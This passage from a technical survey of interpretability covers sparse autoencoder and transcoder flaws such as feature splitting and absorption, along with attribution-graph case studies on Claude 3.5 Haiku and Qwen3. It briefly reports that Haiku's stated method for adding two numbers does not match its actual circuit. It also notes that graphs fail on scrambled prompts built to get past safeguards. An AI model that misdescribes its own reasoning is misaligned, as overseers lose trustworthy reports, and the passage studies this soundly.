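People also find patterns in random directions. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for a common theme in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction in the language model BERT. The annotators found one in 80% of cases for the model's own dimensions and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. A likely reason is that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in the activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The patterns also depended on the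 text collection. One dimension received three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections. Testing a label on a new collection can reveal that it fits only the original one.

### Feature splitting

A correct label may still describe a narrower feature than the researcher was looking for. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A feature that stands for saying "during" should be active on all twelve, but every feature they found was active on only some of them. Features in larger CLTs also appeared to be less general. This is feature splitting, in which several narrower features replace a general one as the dictionary gets wider.

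Training for sparsity favors splitting general features into specific ones. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for punctuation marks in general and others for what is specific to commas, periods and question marks. Each comma then needs two active features. If the comma feature's decoder direction also includes what all punctuation marks have in common, one active feature is enough. A wide enough dictionary can do the same for every punctuation mark and drop the general feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the lost category may be the one that matters for the model's behavior.

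Some splits are easy to understand. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and looked for features that indicate a word's first letter. In one SAE, they found a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L". To find such splits automatically, they trained classifiers on one feature, then two, and so on. They counted a feature as part of a split if adding it raised the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, by more than 0.03. By this measure, SAEs with a lower L0 split features more often.

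But a split doesn't prove that the model distinguishes the cases. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data drawn from two clusters in a 100-dimensional space. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two features. The loss can therefore favor splitting even when the data contain no finer distinctions. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that at least ten features together represented a single yes-or-no property of a name's position. Most of these features were active on different small sets of prompts with no recognizable theme.

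### Grouping the pieces again

Grouping features into supernodes partly compensates for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They can then reason about "say 'during'" as one step, even though the dictionary has no single feature for it.

Grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably discards information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts. If one prompt activates three of the "during" features and another activates four others, the two graphs share no "during" feature, and only the researcher's judgment connects them.

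Ameisen and colleagues found that automatic grouping did not work well enough, but there has been some progress since. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) compared ways of grouping SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. Grouping by decoder direction did not separate features for colors, days of the week and temperatures, but grouping by which features are active together did. This method finds features that describe one subject across many texts, whereas a supernode should contain features that play the same role on one prompt, which may have little else in common.

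### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Splitting can also be incomplete. In feature absorption, a general feature remains but does not activate in some cases where a narrower feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues use a small example to show why training produces these gaps.

Let $w_1$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ its direction for the word "short". Both have length one, and they are at right angles. The activation is $w_1$ on other words that start with S and $w_1 + w_2$ on "short". A dictionary with two features has the following encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1:

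$$e_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad e_2 = w_2, \qquad d_1 = w_1, \quad d_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

At $\delta = 0$, each feature stands for one concept. On the word "short", the activations are $1-\delta$ for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, which gives the reconstruction

$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

This is exact for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value over another. The sum of the activations, which an L1 penalty minimizes, does depend on $\delta$. If "short" occurs with probability $p_{11}$ and other S words with probability $p_{10}$, the average penalty is proportional to

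$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where feature 1 does not activate on "short" and feature 2 represents both concepts. With probabilities of 5% and 20%, absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25.

The absorbing decoder direction $d_2$ is longer than the original, but the incentive to absorb remains even under penalties that take this length into account, such as the one Ameisen and colleagues use for CLTs. If the penalty on each feature is its activation times the length of its decoder direction, the total on "short" still falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. TopK dictionaries have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many features can be active, so absorption makes room for another feature.

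Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned absorption. If the narrower concept occurred on its own 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature's activation was 0.67 instead of 1 when both concepts were present. A weak activation may therefore mean that the concept is fully present but partly represented by another feature.

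### Absorption in trained language models

Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of single words. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the model's activations, and looked for the SAE features that matched the probe best. In an SAE with 16,000 features at layer 3, one feature matched "starts with S" well, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on "short", even though both the probe and the model identify that word's first letter correctly. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

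The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active as the main feature, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching it off lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, which showed that the model was using the "starts with S" part of the feature.

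Chanin and colleagues measured how often this happens by examining words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the SAE's features for that letter. They counted a word as absorbed if switching off one feature had a much larger effect than switching off any other, and that feature's decoder pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

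The average absorption rate reached about 35% in some SAEs. It was higher at 65,000 features than at 16,000, and higher when fewer features were active. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the width or L0 reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

The true rate could be higher, because the measure leaves out cases where the general feature is weakly active or several features share the absorbed part. However, Shi and colleagues note that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the measure miscounts a word. All these results come from one spelling task, and the measure fails after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter to the position where the model answers.

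In an attribution graph, absorption can make one mechanism look like two. The graph for "snake" might show a path through a "starts with S" feature, while the graph for "short" shows a path straight from the word's own feature to the output. A researcher could conclude that the model memorized the spelling of "short", even if it uses the same direction for both words. Transcoders showed less absorption than SAEs in an earlier comparison, but their training similarly encourages it.

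### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training loss to protect general features. A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest uses only the first $m_1$ features, the next uses the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full width. Each must reconstruct the activation by itself:

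$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \text{other loss terms}$$

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the general feature does not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary cannot represent the initial S. In the two-feature example, absorption lowers the L1 penalty on "short" by $\lambda\delta$ but adds $\delta^2$ to the error of the smallest dictionary. The total loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$ instead of $\delta = 1$. For $\lambda = 0.1$, the general feature keeps 95% of its activation.

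Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a known hierarchy of concepts. When a narrower concept was present, general features were inactive in the standard SAE but stayed active in the Matryoshka SAE. They also tracked a feature for female words across standard SAEs of different widths, trained on a small language model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, it was active on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In one with 1,000 features, it no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

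On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than standard SAEs with the same L0 of 40. They also did better at classifying text and removing chosen concepts, and they often maintained or improved their performance as width increased, while other designs got worse. However, they left slightly more variance unexplained, which Bussmann and colleagues call a minor drawback, and took somewhat longer to train.

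The nested loss imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary whether or not the model has one. Shi and colleagues point out that finding a general feature in the smallest dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model uses that feature.

Two methods try to reduce absorption without nesting. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes masking that breaks up patterns of words occurring together, so that a narrow feature is a less reliable substitute for a general one. The masking reduced absorption in SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (2026) presents a penalty for using different features to represent the same content across inputs. The penalty reduced splitting and absorption, with reconstruction quality no worse than that of the best existing methods.

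### Choosing the wrong number of active features

Too low an L0 can damage features even when the concepts have no hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with five concepts, of which an average of two were present at a time. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When the researchers continued training this SAE with an L0 of 1.8, the features for the other four concepts each took on some of the first. When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, their features took on a negative amount of it.

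Mixing reduces the average error when a dictionary has too few active features to represent every concept present, because each decoder direction also includes concepts that often occur alongside its own. In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average, but the SAE could activate only five features. Under this limit, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, while the trained one, with mixed features, had an error of 2.73.

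This is a problem for comparisons that rank dictionaries by reconstruction error at equal L0. If L0 is too low, the dictionary with worse features can score better. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but in the artificial data it left many features correct, while an L0 that was too low affected all of them.

No one knows how many concepts are present in a real activation, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for mixed features indirectly, by measuring the average similarity between decoder directions. Mixed features share components, which makes their directions more similar. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The features were also most useful for classifying text when L0 was near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including those Google DeepMind recommends from Gemma Scope 2.

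The best L0 seems to depend on the test, since Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest single features for first letters at an L0 of 25 to 100. Features missed many words below that range and responded to too many above it. It is also unclear how the figure of 200 applies to transcoders, which have less to represent at each layer than a residual-stream SAE.

A strong sparsity penalty can also erase narrow features altogether. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although here the general feature replaces the narrow ones. Suppose $k$ related concepts, such as different fruits, are present at once. Each consists of a shared direction plus an individual part of length $\alpha$. Using a separate feature for each gives no error but costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity. Using one shared feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared feature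 is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the threshold is 2 for two concepts and 1.11 for ten. In artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. SAEs for Pythia-160M showed the predicted pattern across families of related words, but only on a measure that was not preregistered. Zhang and colleagues developed it after finding that their preregistered measure depended mostly on family size.

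### Whether any width gives the right units

If splitting, absorption and mixing were only training problems, an ideal dictionary might still exist. Its entries would form a unique and complete list, and none of them would break down into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues call such entries canonical units, and tested whether SAEs get closer to this list as they get wider.

One test of completeness moved features from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. A feature counted as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. When an SAE with 1,536 features was compared with one with 768, 657 of the larger SAE's features (43%) were new, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding a new feature usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information.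 The other features usually made reconstruction worse when added, since the smaller SAE already represented the same content, but they could replace similar features there.

Some of the replacements resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once. A small dictionary might have three features for colors and three for shapes, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary with nine features could have one for each combination and use only one at a time. Training for sparsity favors the combined features even if the model represents color and shape separately.

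Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE expressed 49,152 directions in terms of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

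From this, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of basic units. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. The evidence that dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that features are combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and Shi and colleagues note that Leask and colleagues did not test whether the parts matter in the model's activations. Absorption could also account for some of the parts. If the Einstein feature has absorbed "starts with E", its decoder direction will contain that concept even if the model represents Einstein as a single unit.

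### Features that the model may not use

Researchers can establish that a feature has a consistent trigger by checking which inputs activate it, but this doesn't show that later layers use what the feature writes. Chanin and colleagues had to switch off the feature for "short" to show that, and few features have been tested this way.

A dictionary may devote many features to something that hardly affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Braun and colleagues (2024), who examined the direction with the largest variance at one point in a model. Replacing its value with values from other inputs had no effect on the output, except at the first token. An ordinary SAE, trained only to reconstruct activations, still used 593 features to represent this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

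## Case studies of single prompts

Researchers check an attribution graph by changing some of its features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the answer respond as the graph predicts. Two prompts for Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrate the procedure, both traced with the CLT that has 30 million features across all layers.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with "95". Because they had checked the features on every addition up to 99 + 99, the feature labels in the graph for this prompt are unusually reliable.

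The graph contains several parallel paths. One computes the last digit of the sum. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum with low or moderate precision. On the least precise one, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for sums near 92. The paths then combine to give 95, the only number between 88 and 96 that ends in 5.

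Ameisen and colleagues call features like "6 + 9" lookup table features, because each acts like one entry in an addition table. The model needs them because no feature can detect a sum in a single step. A feature that receives information about two numbers $x$ and $y$ adds up a contribution from each, so its input before the threshold has the form $h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

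A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both $1+4$ and $2+3$, so its inputs on the two would total more than twice the threshold. Its inputs on $1+3$ and $2+4$ have the same total, because they use the same numbers in the same positions. The feature would therefore also be active on at least one of these, although they sum to 4 and 6. A lookup feature avoids this error because it only has to detect one combination. A later feature can then collect all the combinations whose sums end in 5, such as $6+9$ and $7+8$.

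To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time by setting each feature to the negative of its original value.

| Suppressed group | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the estimate near 92 mostly survives, and the answer becomes 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The same path weakens, and the answer becomes 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The estimate weakens, and the last-digit path is unaffected |
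| "6 + 9" lookup features | The answer spreads over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | The answer spreads over a wider range |

Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact digits of the model's answers. The answer 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But then suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91. The finding that suppressing one path leaves the other mostly intact is more robust.

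Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the "6 + 9" feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In one text, Haiku had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the original prompt alone, because the text contains no plus sign and the change matches the feature's label. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

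The published diagram leaves out some of the manual work. Each box is a supernode, a group of features combined by hand, and the features in the low-precision boxes vary in precision.

Ameisen and colleagues did not repeat the trace with a narrower dictionary, so what it would miss can only be inferred. The last-digit path is probably the most vulnerable, because a full addition table for single digits has 55 entries, ignoring order, and each needs its own feature. If the dictionary lacked a feature for "6 + 9", an error node would supply the input to "sum ends in 5", and the trace would stop there. A researcher would still see that Haiku estimates the sum, but not how it gets the last digit right. The 18-layer research model, traced with a narrower CLT, has similar but less precise addition features. The difference may come from the model rather than the CLT, since the model gets 98.6% of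 these additions right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The output is the same either way, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate step inside the model.

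The graph has two branches that meet at a group of features labeled "say Austin". In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "say Austin". In the other, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which also promotes "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the path through Texas and the direct one.

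Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not the Texas features. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital.

These tests show that the Texas features matter, but they would give the same result for features that merely help the model produce "Austin". Swapping features is a more specific test. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The state is therefore a replaceable input to the later part of the circuit.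 Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes needed much stronger activations, which may mean that those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

The swap depends on how the features are grouped, since the researchers replace a whole cluster of Texas features with one of California features. They chose the labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

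A narrower dictionary could mislead a researcher here in a different way than in the addition case. Suppose it had a general feature for US states but none for Texas. The general feature wouldn't distinguish Texas from California, so the information needed to choose "Austin" over "Sacramento" would have to come from an error node or directly from the Dallas features. The shortcut would then look like the main mechanism in the graph, and a researcher might conclude that the model had memorized the answer. Even a fairly narrow dictionary probably has a feature for Texas, but the risk is greater for questions about obscure places. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that earlier work found two-step circuits like the Dallas example in Gemma 2 2B.

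### Rhyme planning in Haiku

When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continues the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for possible final words on the newline token, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, waiting until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

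The researchers intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to choose a transition that suits "habit". In a test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, often after rewriting the whole line.

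Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the dictionary lacks features for some of the planned words. A wider dictionary could help show which explanation is right, because tracing a plan to say "rabbit" requires a feature that distinguishes "rabbit" from other words with the same ending.

### Planning across model sizes

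*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tests for planning in five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. Its definition of planning has two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write text that leads up to the word. Reading a future word from the model's activations is not enough to show planning, because the model might not use that information.

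The simplest tests require the model to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Similar tasks require choosing between "is" and "are" before a count of animals, or between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" before a noun.

| Task | Examples | Less common answer | Performance on that answer |
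|---|---|---|---|
| "a" or "an" | 458 | "an" | Never correct at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, intermediate at 4 and 8 billion, over 80% correct at 14 billion |
| "is" or "are" | 360 | "is" | Poor up to 4 billion parameters, perfect from 8 billion |
| "el" or "la" | 411 | "la" | Improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

On the second task, the small models worked out the right number but produced ungrammatical phrases such as "there are 1 dog", so their failures were not due to the difficulty of the questions.

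In the larger models' graphs for the first task, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". The researchers identified such planning features automatically and set them to zero on prompts the model got right, which made "an" less likely. On prompts the model got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the correct word was "a", which the models produce by default.

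The "accountant" feature influences the score of "an" mostly through later features rather than directly. When the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also responded to the interventions, but they had far fewer planning features active on prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. This suggests that the mechanism exists in these models but is not reliably active.

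Dictionary limits complicate some of these comparisons. In the "is" or "are" task, planning features were common for the number 1 but rare for larger numbers. The researchers could not tell whether the models lack planning features for larger numbers or the transcoders failed to capture them.

The researchers collected 985 first lines for rhyming couplets, and Qwen3-14B completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. The graphs show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break cause attention heads to attend to the first line and copy features for its final sound.

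To change the rhyme, the researchers suppressed the original sound features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The two largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning. The words leading up to the rhyme often changed too, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers kept steering toward the new rhyme and gave the model the second line without its last word, it was equally likely to finish with the new rhyme whether the line was the old or the new version.

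These models thus did not show the same behavior as Haiku. Model size may be the reason, but the dictionaries and the features that the researchers changed also differed. In Qwen3, a rhyme such as "-ayed" is split between one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. The automatic search missed many such features, so the steering was probably incomplete.

The largest models showed some planning over short phrases. For example, a feature that promotes "night" could lead the model to write "in the night". But only about 10% of Qwen3-14B's steered outputs were coherent, contained the target word and adapted the preceding words to it.

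### Replications in small open models

Researchers can also check a graph against an independent explanation when the model's circuit is already known. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a CLT for the same model, with 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 across 12 layers. The researchers built a graph for this one prompt, selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers, and examined them on about 100 versions of the sentence with different starting years.

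The most influential features promoted larger numbers, in line with the known circuit. One was active before later dates in ordinary text, including a date in Roman numerals. But its effect on the answer hardly depended on the starting year, so it promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features affected the answer only for a narrow range of starting years, one for years 6 to 14 and another only for year 11. One fairly influential feature favored small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

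The trace also turned up features that the neuron study had not reported. One promotes even numbers after an odd year, and in ordinary text it is active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire considers the overall picture less clean than the original circuit. The narrow features look like the result of feature splitting, and a trace over many prompts might have put less weight on them. The comparison also considered each feature's direct effect on the output separately and did not test how the features work together, which may explain why some features' effects did not match the text that activates them.

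In another replication, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labeled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A mechanism can therefore be more widely shared than the overlap between graphs suggests.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't control what Haiku learned from, so Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models in the style of GPT-2. The share of English in the training text ranged from 90% to 20%, with the rest divided among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a CLT for each model and scored every feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

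$$H(f) = -\sum_{l} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the text sequences that activate feature $f$. After normalization, a feature active in only one language scores 0, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were low in the early and late layers and high in the middle, whatever the share of English. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English, so a shared middle stage does not require English as the dominant language. The pattern was absent in a model with four layers. Harrasse and colleagues could also change the output language by intervening on a small number of frequently active features in the last layers.

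### Tracing an agent's memory

By 2026, researchers were applying the same tools to software agents. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store facts about a user between conversations. Such an agent writes down new facts, manages the store by adding, updating or deleting entries, and reads from it to answer questions. An error in any of these steps can lead to the same fluent wrong answer.

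Mao and colleagues traced 200 graphs for each step in each model and selected the ten features that recurred most often. On other prompts, they set these features to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred output. The table gives the difference between this change and the change from removing random features in the same layers.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
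| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, only the features for managing the store had a detectable effect. The same order appeared in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. They also used the difference between the circuits to identify which step had caused a wrong answer. This method was correct 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of the agent's steps.

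A model can have an ability even when no circuit for it is found. The smallest model still answered 34% of questions correctly, so it must have been reading some of the stored facts in a way these features did not capture. The lower values in the larger models can also be misleading. When Mao and colleagues removed 100 features for the writing step instead of ten, the difference for the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.224 to 0.358, which suggests the larger model spreads this step over more features.

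### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which freezing the attention patterns hides the main step. In the first, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Language models often do this by induction, in which an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. The graph for this prompt shows that information about "Sally" moved from the first sentence to the end, but not that the head chose "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

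Attribution graphs have the same problem with multiple-choice questions. When asked for the year World War II ended, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which does not explain how the model identified B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated further by hand and found three features that are active on correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial. They suspect that the features draw attention to the correct option, but the graph does not show this.

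Attention also matters in circuits that otherwise look complete. In the prompts about the opposite of "small", the features for antonyms seem to act on the features for "large" by changing where heads attend, but the graph contains no edge for this step.

Ameisen and colleagues propose to attribute attention to pairs of features. Before normalization, the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$ depends on a score computed from both residual streams. Since each residual stream is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, the score splits into one term per pair:

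$$x_t^T\, W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_i \sum_j c_i^T\, W_{QK}\, c'_j$$

The $c_i$ are the contributions at token $t$, the $c'_j$ are those at token $s$, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for each head. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term should pair a feature for "the current word is Aunt" with one for "the previous word was Aunt", and neither feature alone would explain the attention.

The main difficulty is the number of feature pairs. The Haiku CLT has about 235 active features per token, so a late head can have about 55,000 feature pairs for every two tokens. Several heads may also perform the same function together, in which case no single head's pairs would explain the behavior.

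Researchers can test a specific guess without examining all pairs. For the Qwen3 couplets, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* identifies the five heads whose attention to the first line dropped most when the researchers suppressed the features for an approaching line break. Redirecting only those heads' attention to the start of the prompt made the model miss many rhymes it had gotten right. Suppressing the line-break features directly did more damage, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

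### Prompts dominated by errors

Error nodes dominated the graph for the scrambled malware request. Ameisen and colleagues were not surprised, because the CLT's training data contained little text like the request. This is a serious limitation for studying prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, since those prompts are often deliberately unusual.

Errors can also hide one step in a graph that otherwise looks normal. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, and the right one depends on the noun. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a test with ten such sentences. The graphs contained features for the planned noun, but often none for the specific measure word. The researchers replaced the features for one noun with those for another, and in the best case the model switched to the matching measure word 52% of the time. When they froze all other features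 so that the noun features could only affect the output directly, the effect was about half as large. Some intermediate step in the MLP layers must therefore produce the rest of the effect, even though the transcoders have no feature for it.

This comparison lets researchers detect a missing step but not identify it. They also need to know which features to change, and a prompt whose graph is almost entirely error nodes gives them few or no features to choose from.

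### Features that were suppressed

A graph contains only active features, but sometimes the model gives an answer because a feature is inactive. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not recognize the name and declined to answer. The graph includes a group of "can't answer" features. These seem to be active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

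When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives $+3$ from the conversation format, $+1$ from the presence of a name and $-5$ from the recognition of Michael Jordan. Its total input is $-1$, so it stays off, and the standard graph omits it and its three edges. A researcher would see why the model favors "Basketball" over other sports but not why it answers at all.

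Lindsey and colleagues compared the two prompts to find which features were missing from the Jordan graph. They could then add those features as targets and trace what had suppressed them. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. These features also helped explain an error that occurred without intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named one that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and suppressing them eventually made it decline to answer.

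The circuit is probably incomplete, because some tests did not fit this account. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan, and many of the interventions needed activations much stronger than those on the original prompts.

Comparing prompts works only if researchers can guess which contrast matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching more generally by switching off active features one at a time and seeing which inactive ones turn on. This would require much of the work that attribution graphs were meant to avoid.

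### How researchers chose the cases

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were not a random sample of what people ask a language model. The published cases come from that quarter. Lindsey and colleagues describe them as existence proofs and expect them to be biased toward mechanisms that their tools can detect. Addition, for instance, allows an exact description of every feature, and the state capital question has an intermediate step that is easy to name in advance.

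A case study can give strong evidence about a single prompt. If replacing the model's representation of Texas with that of California changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", a representation of the state helps determine the answer on that prompt, however many other prompts the researchers tried first. But researchers can't infer from the swap how often Haiku answers such questions in two steps, or how often a graph would correctly show that it did. To estimate these frequencies, they have to fix the prompts and the measure of success before they look at the graphs.

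## Statistics of feature connections across many prompts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the encoder and decoder directions used to compute it are the same on every prompt. Researchers can therefore try to look for general rules in the dictionary itself. Ameisen and colleagues found, for example, that features for harmful requests receive input from many features for specific kinds of harm. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which applies this approach to CLTs for image models, notes that SAEs would need attributions over a large dataset to give a similar overview.

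### Virtual weights

A feature can influence a later feature through the residual stream at the same token, through attention heads, or through other features in between. Only the first route has a strength that never changes. For a CLT, this virtual weight is the inner product of the target's encoder direction with the sum of everything the source writes before the target reads:

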